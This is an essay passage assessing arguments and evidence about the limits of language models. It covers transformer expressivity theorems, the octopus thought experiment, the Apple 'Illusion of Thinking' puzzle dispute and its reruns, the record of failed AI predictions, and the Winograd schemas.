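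In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution, backpropagation, which others had discovered earlier in various forms. They replaced the sudden jump at the threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. Calculus then gives the effect of each weight on the final error, working backwards from the last layer. Their networks learned exclusive-or and its extension to more inputs, where the task is to tell whether the number of 1s is odd.

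This did not contradict the theorem, because the networks had a layer that the single unit lacks. It weakened the conjecture but did not quite refute it, because backpropagation was not guaranteed to find good weights, and Minsky and Papert objected in the book's expanded 1988 edition that successes on small problems might not carry over to large ones. Their objection was reasonable, but the conjecture is now plainly false. Networks with many layers recognise faces, translate documents and form the core of every large language model.

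Many people had meanwhile taken the book as proof that the whole neural network approach was dead. Papert (1988), who wrote the book with Minsky, said it had shown "something much less than this".

The opposite mistake is to think that backpropagation disproved the theorem. No training will ever make a single threshold unit compute exclusive-or, so Minsky had a point when he complained in a later interview of a "false rumor" that a slightly different way of training had overcome the limitations. He said the rumour had also stopped people from studying the limits of networks with many layers but no loops.

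### One pass and many passes

Researchers have since studied those limits closely, because a transformer is a network of this kind whenever it produces a single token. It has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel, using the results of the previous layer. A longer input adds parallel work but no layers. If a problem requires a chain of steps that grows with the input, a model that has to answer immediately may have too few layers to solve it.

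In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a network of threshold units, like the ones above, can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one pass. Longer inputs may require more units, but not exponentially more, and the number of layers stays the same. They assumed that the transformer stores its internal numbers with limited precision, as real ones do.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists swaps of the cups, such as first with third, then second with fifth. A person can find the ball by following the swaps one at a time. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that no network of threshold units with a fixed number of layers and a manageable number of units can do this for lists of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem puts one-pass transformers in a limited class, but the conclusion that they can't track the ball through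 lists of every length also depends on this conjecture.

A test score could hardly refute that conclusion, because it concerns lists of every length. For any particular length, say 50 swaps, a big enough transformer might find the ball in one pass. A mathematical construction that handles lists of every length with a fixed number of layers would count against the conclusion.

The limit loosens when the model can write before it answers. It can write down where the ball is after each swap, then read that back on the next pass and handle one more swap. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps a slightly idealised transformer. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve the cups problem and any other problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory.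 If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power of the length. Computer scientists usually treat these as the feasible problems.

These results are about whether suitable weights exist, and training may fail to find them, as it might have for exclusive-or. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small transformers on problems including repeatedly rearranging five items. Shallow models did well when they learned to write out the intermediate results and poorly when they had to answer directly.

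Most current language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so the one-pass limit does not apply to their final answers. But long reasoning takes more computation, since every token requires another pass, and an early mistake can make the later steps wrong.

### Limits at any scale

Some recent papers argue for much broader conclusions. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) describe limits that they say no amount of scaling will remove. They conclude, for example, that every language model must hallucinate, by which they mean give incorrect answers.

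Their opening proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonalisation. It numbers all language models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. The correct answer to question 7, for example, differs from model 7's answer. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

These correct answers have nothing to do with the world. If question 7 asks for the capital of France and model 7 says Paris, this definition makes Paris wrong. The theorem shows that no model agrees with every possible way of assigning answers to questions, but a model could still be right about every question that anyone actually asks.

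Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model makes infinitely many errors, but their proof contains a small error. It needs a rule that returns to each model infinitely often, but the rule they give, *k* mod (*k* + 1), always equals *k*, so it reaches each model only once. A different rule would fix the proof, though the correct answers would be just as artificial.

A better argument uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops. Suppose a model outputs yes or no for every program and is wrong about only finitely many. A programmer could add a table correcting those errors and get a procedure that is right about every program, which Turing proved impossible. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. But a model that can also output "I don't know" can avoid error. The argument also applies to all other software, so it gives no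 reason to expect language models to do worse.

The most practical limit that Mohsin and colleagues describe concerns facts with no pattern to them, such as the birthdays of little-known people. A model can't work these out from other facts, so each one has to appear in its training data. For *m* such yes-or-no facts and a permitted error rate *ε*, they claim that the number of training examples must grow at least as fast as *m*/*ε*² times a logarithm. That is too pessimistic if the examples are accurate. If the facts turn up equally often, a learner that remembers every answer it sees needs only about *m* ln(*m*/*δ*) examples to know them all with probability 1 − *δ*. For a million facts and 99% confidence, that is about 18 million examples. The underlying point still holds, because some facts turn up very rarely or not at all, and a model can only guess at those. But a system that looks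 them up in a database doesn't need to have memorised them, and Mohsin and colleagues accept that this reduces errors.

They also argue that training a model to predict likely text favours completing patterns over drawing inferences. This claim is about a training method, and experiments can provide evidence against it. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions, so a failure caused by training only on prediction may not affect those models.

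### What "universal" leaves out

A few months later, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) seemed to argue the opposite. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, they argue that a language model generating text token by token is a universal computer, meaning that with the right instructions and unlimited memory it can carry out any procedure that any computer can.

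The proof starts from a known universal machine with 1,857 rules. Each rule reads two symbols at the front of a string and adds one or two symbols to the end. An automated search found a prompt that makes one of Meta's Llama 4 models apply every rule correctly. Running a program means applying these rules repeatedly while moving along the string, so a model that never gets a rule wrong can run any program. The string serves as the memory and can grow far longer than the text the model reads at one time.

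Untrained networks with random weights could do the same. Lewandowski and colleagues left these networks unchanged and trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols into a form that produced the right responses. The untrained networks are universal but can't hold a conversation, so universality has little to do with usefulness. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves "programmability", meaning how easily a person can get the model to do what they want.

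Universality also doesn't determine who supplies the method. If a person has to write every step of planning a wedding into the prompt, that person has done most of the planning.

It also does not guarantee reliability. In the demonstration, the model always chose its most probable token, and all 1,857 rules had to work every time. A model that applied each rule with 99.99% accuracy would complete 10,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Each tiny step also takes at least one pass through a network with billions of parameters, while an ordinary processor does the same step almost instantly. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of a computation limits what people can get from a model in practice.

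They still infer that the failures other researchers have reported, for instance in planning and mathematical reasoning, are not due to inherent computational limits. This is right in their sense, because some prompt exists for every computable task. But if nobody can find the prompt, or it works one time in ten, the model lacks the capability in the sense that matters to someone who wants the task done.

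The two papers are compatible. A universal computer can do whatever other computers can, and none of them can solve the halting problem. Neither result settles how well AI can do most of what people want from it, because those tasks are certainly computable but a model may or may not do them accurately at a reasonable price. No score on such tasks, perfect or terrible, would contradict universality or Mohsin and colleagues' theorem about halting. Anyone who doubts the claim about Llama 4 can rerun the 1,857 rules with the same prompt and settings, and a single wrong output would invalidate the demonstration.

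### Bender and Koller's octopus

Other arguments leave computing power aside and hold that the training data lack something the machine needs. The best known is by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). It has three premises:

1. A language model learns only from form, which for written language means the marks on the page.
2. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form and something outside language, in particular what the speaker intends to communicate.
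3. Nobody can learn that relation from form alone.

They conclude that training a model to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

To support the third premise, Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

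In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, the computer scientist Samuel Bowman (2021) calls the argument convincing on some mainstream definitions of meaning but not on all. He points out that, under the second premise's definition, a translation program could build a detailed internal model of the world from text, consult it for every sentence, and still have no access to meaning. So the conclusion alone doesn't predict how well a model will do at text-only tasks. It also doesn't cover models that learn from images as well as text.

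Bowman is right about the conclusion, but the bear story does include a prediction. Bender and Koller put the islander's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and printed its useless replies. Today's chatbots give sensible advice, but they learned from online text, which includes a great deal about bears and fighting them off, whereas the octopus had read only the islanders' chat. The chatbots' success shows that a model can give useful advice about bears without having met one. If meaning requires contact with bears, that success doesn't show that the model knows what "bear" means.

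The second premise can also be disputed on other grounds. Borchmann, following Mańczak, holds that people can define most words using other words and have to take only a few as given, like the axioms of mathematics. A model could then use "justice" correctly by learning how it relates to "law", "fairness" and "crime". "Perpetual motion machine" is also meaningful, although it refers to nothing in the world. The undefined words must still get their meaning from somewhere, which concedes something to Bender and Koller, but on this account the gap is much smaller than they suggest.

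Experiments bear more directly on the third premise. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained on text, a few examples that matched words such as "left" to positions in a simple grid. The largest version could often apply direction words that the examples had not included. The examples linked words to something like a world, so Bender and Koller could say that GPT-3 learned the connection from them. But a few examples would not have been enough if text contained no information about how directions relate to one another, so GPT-3 must already have learned most of that structure from text.

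### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun made a similar argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, with an example anyone could test. It is obvious to people that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. LeCun said he believed that no text in the world explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it, because the information "is just not present in any text".

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cited LeCun's example as a prediction that had failed within about a year, since GPT-4 answered such questions easily. GPT-4 probably didn't learn the answer from the podcast, because nearly all the text in its initial training predates October 2021. A defender of LeCun could point out that GPT-4 also accepts images, so it isn't a clean test of what a model can learn from text alone.

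The argument is weakest where it assumes that text contains only what people explicitly state. Even if nobody had written down the rule about objects on tables, people write about trays of drinks, suitcases on trolleys and passengers in carts, and a learner can work out from these that things usually move with whatever supports them.

A correct answer to LeCun's exact question would still be weak evidence that a model understands how objects move. The answer also depends on the object and how the table moves. If someone jerks the table hard enough, a smooth glass may slide or fall over, and a marble may stay almost where it was while the table moves beneath it. If a model trained only on text got many new cases right, including ones where the object does not follow the table, that would refute the claim that text lacks the information. If it knew only the standard answer, LeCun would be wrong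 about his example but perhaps right about physical knowledge in general.

### Meaning without context

Proofs about learning language from text go back to E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 studied a learner that hears only grammatical sentences and is never told that a sentence is ungrammatical. Suppose the language might be infinite or might consist of just the sentences heard so far. If the learner guesses that it is infinite, it may be wrong and nothing it hears will correct it. If it always guesses the smaller language, it will never settle on the infinite one. Gold's learner must identify the grammar exactly. A language model only has to estimate how probable different sentences are, so it is not the kind of learner Gold described.

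Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, start from the probabilities instead. They ask how often a listener can recover what a speaker means from the utterance alone. If *M* is the intended meaning, *U* the utterance and *C* the context, they split the listener's uncertainty into two parts:

*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*)

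On the left is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance. The first term on the right is what would remain even if the listener also knew the context, and Cheng and Cotterell assume that this is usually small. The second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. With *N* possible meanings, the probability *p* of choosing the right one satisfies

*p* ≤ 1 − (*H*(*M* | *U*) − *h*(*p*)) / log₂(*N* − 1)

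where *h*(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the choice is right. If an utterance always leaves four meanings equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits and the formula gives a maximum of 25%, exactly what a listener would get by guessing. More training data can't raise this ceiling, because the missing information isn't in the utterance.

Cheng and Cotterell tested the ceiling on about 905,000 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles. The task was to identify the pronoun in each utterance, even if it was unspoken. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the listener can tell who they mean, as in "have chewing gum?", and about a fifth of the utterances left it out. The estimated ceiling was about 93%. A simple rule that used the pronoun if it was present and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%, and none of the six models did much better. The largest model had 14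 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that leading models might get closer to the ceiling.

The estimate may be too low. For this task it is based on only thirteen forms of utterance, one for each of twelve pronouns and one for a missing pronoun, which seems to ignore the clues in the other words. A model that used those clues well might score more than 93%, which would be evidence against the estimate, but the theorem would still hold.

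The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Its "context" includes everything outside the current utterance, even the earlier conversation, which a body of text usually contains and a chatbot can read before it replies. A person who found "have chewing gum?" on a slip of paper would face the same limit as the models. To learn how much language models are missing, researchers could give them the preceding lines of dialogue and measure how much of the remaining gap is due to information found only in the picture. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of added context to future work.

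## What follows from present failures and from past predictions that failed?

Cheng and Cotterell had a theorem to support their ceiling, but many people who argue about the limits of machines have only the historical record. Sceptics see today's systems fail at a task and infer that such systems can't do it. Their opponents expect the new claim of "never" to turn out false because earlier ones did. Both arguments generalise from known cases, so both can mislead if those cases are unusual.

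### Underclaiming

Bowman uses "underclaiming" for statements by researchers that make the best current systems sound much less capable than they are. He wrote in 2021, and the models he discussed are long obsolete, but the mistakes he describes are still easy to make.

One of his examples involves SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a question about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each paragraph, of a kind that rarely fools people. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A system correctly answered John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

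Bowman compares the best system that Jia and Liang studied with two later systems. The scores, out of 100, measure how much a system's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| System | Year | Original paragraphs | With the most damaging of several sentences | With one sentence chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

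Errors on the altered paragraphs fell by about half in two years. Yet Bowman found papers from 2020 and later that cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

This is partly because careful analysis takes time. Bowman took ten papers at random from a 2021 conference. None analysed a model released after the summer of 2019, and five analysed only BERT. The choice of model can make a large difference. On one set of Winograd sentences, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have tested with much the same code, scored 96%. Anyone who surveys such papers will be comparing old models' failures with the successes of newer models.

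Another mistake is to draw general conclusions from scores on tests that researchers build by asking people to write questions a particular model gets wrong, and keeping only those. That model is certain to score zero, however rarely it makes mistakes elsewhere, and similar models will do badly too. Even a careful person could score zero on such a test, because people often disagree about the right answer and a test-maker could collect the questions on which that person was in the minority. The questions can help researchers learn what kinds of mistake a model makes, but the score doesn't show how often it makes them. Bowman found papers that nevertheless used such scores to make general claims, for example that language models ignore negation.

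Bowman also criticises hype, including a prominent 2018 claim that machine translation had reached human parity. But he thinks belittling systems is a poor way to prevent their misuse. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to believe researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings that it is biased.

### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

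A much larger dispute began in June 2025, over reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained to write out long working before they answer. At Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, looked for a way to test them without the usual mathematics problems. Models had done worse on the 2025 edition of one American school competition than on the 2024 edition, although people had done better, which suggested that the models had seen the older problems in training. The Apple group chose four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

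- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours, and have to change sides without moving backwards. This takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
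- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The group collected 25 answers from each model for each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 beat their non-reasoning counterparts on puzzles of medium difficulty, but not on the easiest ones. As the puzzles grew, every model's accuracy fell to about zero, which happened at around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Including an algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers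 to generalizable reasoning".

The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal both reported the collapse. The software developer Simon Willison was less impressed. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025), he admitted that he had only skimmed the research but thought it was a more thorough version of the trick questions people already used to expose the failings of language models.

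### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the results came from the design of the experiments. He credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, and according to The Decoder he later described the piece as a joke filled with errors. But one of its objections is correct. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three can't bring six or more pairs across the river safely, and Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures.

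Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. He estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write one move of the Tower of Hanoi, and Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens. The last column below shows the chance that an imaginary model would produce a perfect solution if it got each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistakes |
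|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

No model could have listed the moves for 15 disks within its output limit, but the moves for eight disks would have fit easily. In a corrected version, Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well before they reached the limit. He suggested that they were cutting their answers short, and quoted an output that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

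He also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could at least reproduce the standard method, which appears in many programming textbooks, but not that they could carry out its steps themselves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure whether models can carry out the steps, just as a teacher who sets an integral wants to see whether the student can solve it without software. The program is the better answer for someone who just needs the list of moves.

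In a revised version of the paper, the Apple group dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They said the latter need a larger boat, which changes the character of the puzzle, and added that most models already failed with three pairs. They had better evidence on the question of length. With eight disks, the models usually made their first wrong move around the 40th or 50th of 255, so they had not simply run out of space or stopped early.

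Something about the larger puzzles in Apple's tests made each move less reliable. Some people blamed the build-up of small errors, which takes the imaginary model in the table from mostly succeeding at eight disks to almost always failing at 12, but a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If it solved 95% of those puzzles and its accuracy per move stayed the same, it should have solved about 66% of the puzzles with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at that size. It also went wrong before the 50th move with 12 disks, although it got through more than 100 moves with ten.

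The experiment with the algorithm is harder to interpret than Shojaee and colleagues suggest. They say the model only had to carry out prescribed steps, which is true for the Tower of Hanoi. For Checker Jumping, however, the prompt told the model to try the possible moves in turn and back out of dead ends. A model following those instructions still has to search for the solution, so its failure does not show that it can't carry out prescribed steps.

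### The reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, with each request starting where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled with as few as four disks, usually because they kept making legal moves that led back to earlier positions.

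The River Crossing results were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably brought 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because the boat holds two complete pairs, so one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time. Nobody is ever separated from their agent, and it takes 197 crossings of the same kind. The hardest puzzle was five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Gemini also had little trouble with boats for two, which can get at most three pairs across. When the Apple group withdrew the impossible puzzles, they relied instead on failures with three pairs. This part of their case therefore did not carry over to Gemini, another model released the same spring.

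A few months later, a team at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each call to the model produced one move and the resulting position. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history.

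At each step the system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If the right move has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

The model's error rate was roughly one in 1,000. With *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and the chance of any mistake in the whole solution is about 0.1%. Without voting, the system would have had practically no chance of finishing. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they were not entirely independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these tended to go wrong together.

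Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate for a single move barely changed as they added disks. So individual moves are not harder in a large puzzle, at least for a model that has the strategy and a clean record of the position. Two likely causes of the earlier failures are therefore the buildup of the model's own text and the difficulty of working out a strategy partway through the puzzle. The buildup of text can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini failed even when it wrote only a few moves at a time. They acknowledge that they did not test whether a model can find the strategy.

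Their success refutes any claim that a system built from language models can't carry out a procedure of a thousand steps, but it is consistent with the statement that the models Apple tested failed when they had to write out a long solution alone. "Fundamental barriers" could mean either claim, so both sides could go on thinking they were right.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) still report the collapse in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and saw sudden falls in accuracy, often of more than 50%. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but also Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was by then more than a year old. The paper argues that a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while one that relies on rough patterns should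 collapse. But it also gives the formula behind the last column of the table above, and by that formula a model that follows the right algorithm with rare slips collapses too. Telling the two apart would require measuring how the error rate per move changes with puzzle size.

### When a failure is informative

A failure counts for more if the researchers gave the system a fair chance to succeed. For a puzzle, this means checking that it has a solution, allowing a long enough answer and wording the question in more than one way. The test should also permit any help that the claim doesn't rule out. Forbidding a model to run programs is fair when testing the claim that it can't carry out long procedures unaided, but it makes the test irrelevant to the claim that AI won't be able to schedule deliveries.

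The failing system should be among the best available, or the report should state how old the system is. Weak systems fail at almost everything, so their failures are poor evidence about strong systems. The evidence is better if successive systems show no improvement on one task while improving on others.

A failure is most informative when researchers know its cause, because they can then predict which changes will remove it and which won't. For example, the one-pass limit on transformers suggests that models will do much better on long chains of steps if they can write the steps down. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports this pattern for problems that require a model to link a chain of equivalence statements. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning failed as soon as the answer required more than one link, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made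 few errors.

Sceptics can draw a testable prediction from the same experiments. In one set of results for reasoning models, the error rate rose from about 0.04% for chains of three links to 0.78% for chains of seven, roughly doubling with each extra link. If the doubling continued, the models would get most chains of 13 links wrong. Anyone can check this on longer chains and newer models, whereas the claim that "language models can't really reason" isn't definite enough to test in this way.

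Even a correct explanation of why a model fails may support only a claim about one method. If someone shows that a model fails because its own earlier text leads it into mistakes, engineers also learn what to fix.

### Translation, chess and Go

The opposite induction starts from the claims of "never" that fell. Four examples come up often, and they did not all say "never".

Bar-Hillel was pessimistic about machine translation in 1960, and he was not alone. In 1966 a committee advising the United States government found little prospect of useful machine translation, and most American funding soon stopped. Systems that learned from existing translations appeared in the late 1980s, and Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Farrell's test with the toy box, 64 years after the original article, counts against Bar-Hillel's claim about the sentence, but his larger claim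 about qualified translators is still in dispute.

Hubert Dreyfus became famous for claiming that computers would never play chess well, but he says he made no such claim. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", describing the programs that existed then. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, beat Dreyfus, and computer scientists treated the game as a refutation. Dreyfus did argue that machines faced a barrier, because they have to count out possibilities whose number grows exponentially, while strong players notice the promising part of the board at once. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by counting out about 200 million positions a second.

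Douglas Hofstadter made a clearer prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. The prediction had no deadline and stood for 18 years. Hofstadter had changed his mind by 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told the New York Times that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", and compared this to flying without flapping wings.

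Sceptics then turned to Go, which offers about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess. Nobody knew how to write a formula for judging who was ahead. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it "may be a hundred years" before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. Both men were estimating how long it would take, and their estimates were much too long. In March 2016 AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It had learned from expert games and from playing itself which moves were worth considering and which positions were good. This was closer to what Dreyfus thought people do than anything in Deep Blue.

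A program that can beat the best players may still lose to weaker ones. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, and it found a strategy that beat KataGo in most games. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. The claim that machines would not beat champions was still false, but it was also wrong to infer from AlphaGo's victory that such programs have no elementary blind spots.

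### What the list leaves out

These stories are not a random sample of claims that machines will never do something, so they don't show how often such claims fail. Imagine that people made 100 such claims in 1960 and that machines have since refuted 20. The 20 make good anecdotes, and a reader who hears only those will think that such claims always fail. The true proportion is at least 20%, but otherwise unknown, because machines may still refute some of the other 80.

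Dreyfus is an example. His loss to a chess program makes a better story than his main criticism, which was of the project of producing intelligence from hand-written rules and symbols. That criticism has held up well, because the systems that now translate and hold conversations learned from data.

Some claims that a thing can never be done have held for centuries. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposed perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: doubling a cube, dividing any angle into three equal parts, and constructing a square with the area of a given circle. All three were later proved impossible with ruler and compass, the last in 1882, and nobody has built a perpetual motion machine. Turing's result on the halting problem has stood since 1936. These claims rest on proofs or on a law supported by countless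 experiments, so their success gives us little reason to trust claims with weaker support, and the failure of Hofstadter's prediction about chess gives us equally little reason to doubt Turing's result.

Confident predictions of success have also failed. In 1954, after a computer translated a few dozen Russian sentences in a demonstration, the linguist Léon Dostert said that machine translation in important fields might be a reality in five years, or perhaps three. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years. Pessimists about both translation and chess were proved wrong only later.

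In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, which uses a good deal of AI in radiology, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That narrower prediction is much easier to defend, but it doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists, because they do more than read images.

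### Aaronson's thesis

Chess and Go share features that many other tasks lack. In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that, for any game or contest with three such features, it is only a matter of years before AI of the current kind matches or beats the best people. The rules must be suitably objective, nobody may have designed the contest specifically to tell people and machines apart, and an AI must be able to learn from suitably many examples of play.

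This is a better induction than "claims of never always fail", because it gives a reason to expect the next case to resemble the last. A learning system needs examples, and it improves by adjusting to whatever its developers can measure. The Riemann hypothesis fits, since Lean provides an objective check for any proposed proof. Surprisingly, the halting problem fits too, since it has definite answers and a programmer can produce endless examples. It doesn't contradict Aaronson's thesis, which is only that machines will match the best people, because people can't solve it either.

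The conditions exclude many tasks. The ARC puzzles, which their designer made to be easy for people and hard for machines, arguably fail the second condition. Raising a child or governing a country has no agreed score, and a hospital may have millions of scans but far fewer with a confirmed diagnosis. Aaronson himself noted that people might care about things that objective contests don't cover.

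The thesis is also hard to refute. If machines still lag at some contest after ten years, a defender can say the machines need more examples or more time. Testing the thesis would require naming a contest, a number of examples and a date in advance.

### How well experts have forecast benchmark scores

Forecasting tournaments fix the date in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to forecast results on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the institute scored the forecasts in 2025, it found that the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The specialists had put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google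 DeepMind both announced gold-level results.

The same advances in language models decided all four questions, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The forecasters also answered before ChatGPT appeared. At the start of 2025, AI Digest asked several hundred people to predict benchmark scores for the end of that year. The typical benchmark forecasts were fairly close, though people badly underestimated how much money AI companies would make. The respondents had chosen to take part and probably followed AI closely, so other experts may still have been too cautious.

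People who underestimate how well AI systems will score on tests can still overestimate how useful those scores show the systems to be. In the first half of 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI tools. Economists had predicted that the tools would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers had predicted 38%, but the programmers took 19% longer with them. Those tools are now out of date and newer ones may well save time, but the forecasters were wrong about systems that already existed and whose benchmark scores they could look up.

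## What does passing a benchmark show about the ability it is named after?

Anyone who expected those programming tools to save time because of their benchmark scores assumed that the scores measured useful skill. Many benchmarks are named after an ability, such as mathematical reasoning or common sense, and people naturally take a high score as evidence that a system has that ability. The evidence is weaker the more easily a system without the ability could have got the same score.

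The Winograd Schema Challenge is a useful case because its designers explained in advance why a machine would need common sense to pass. After machines passed, some of the designers explained what they had got wrong.

### Why the Winograd sentences seemed to require common sense

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in his 1972 dissertation. Levesque's best-known pair is:

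- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

In the first sentence "it" means the trophy, and in the second it means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both, so a reader seems to need to know that a thing must be smaller than its container. Bar-Hillel's toy box example requires much the same knowledge.

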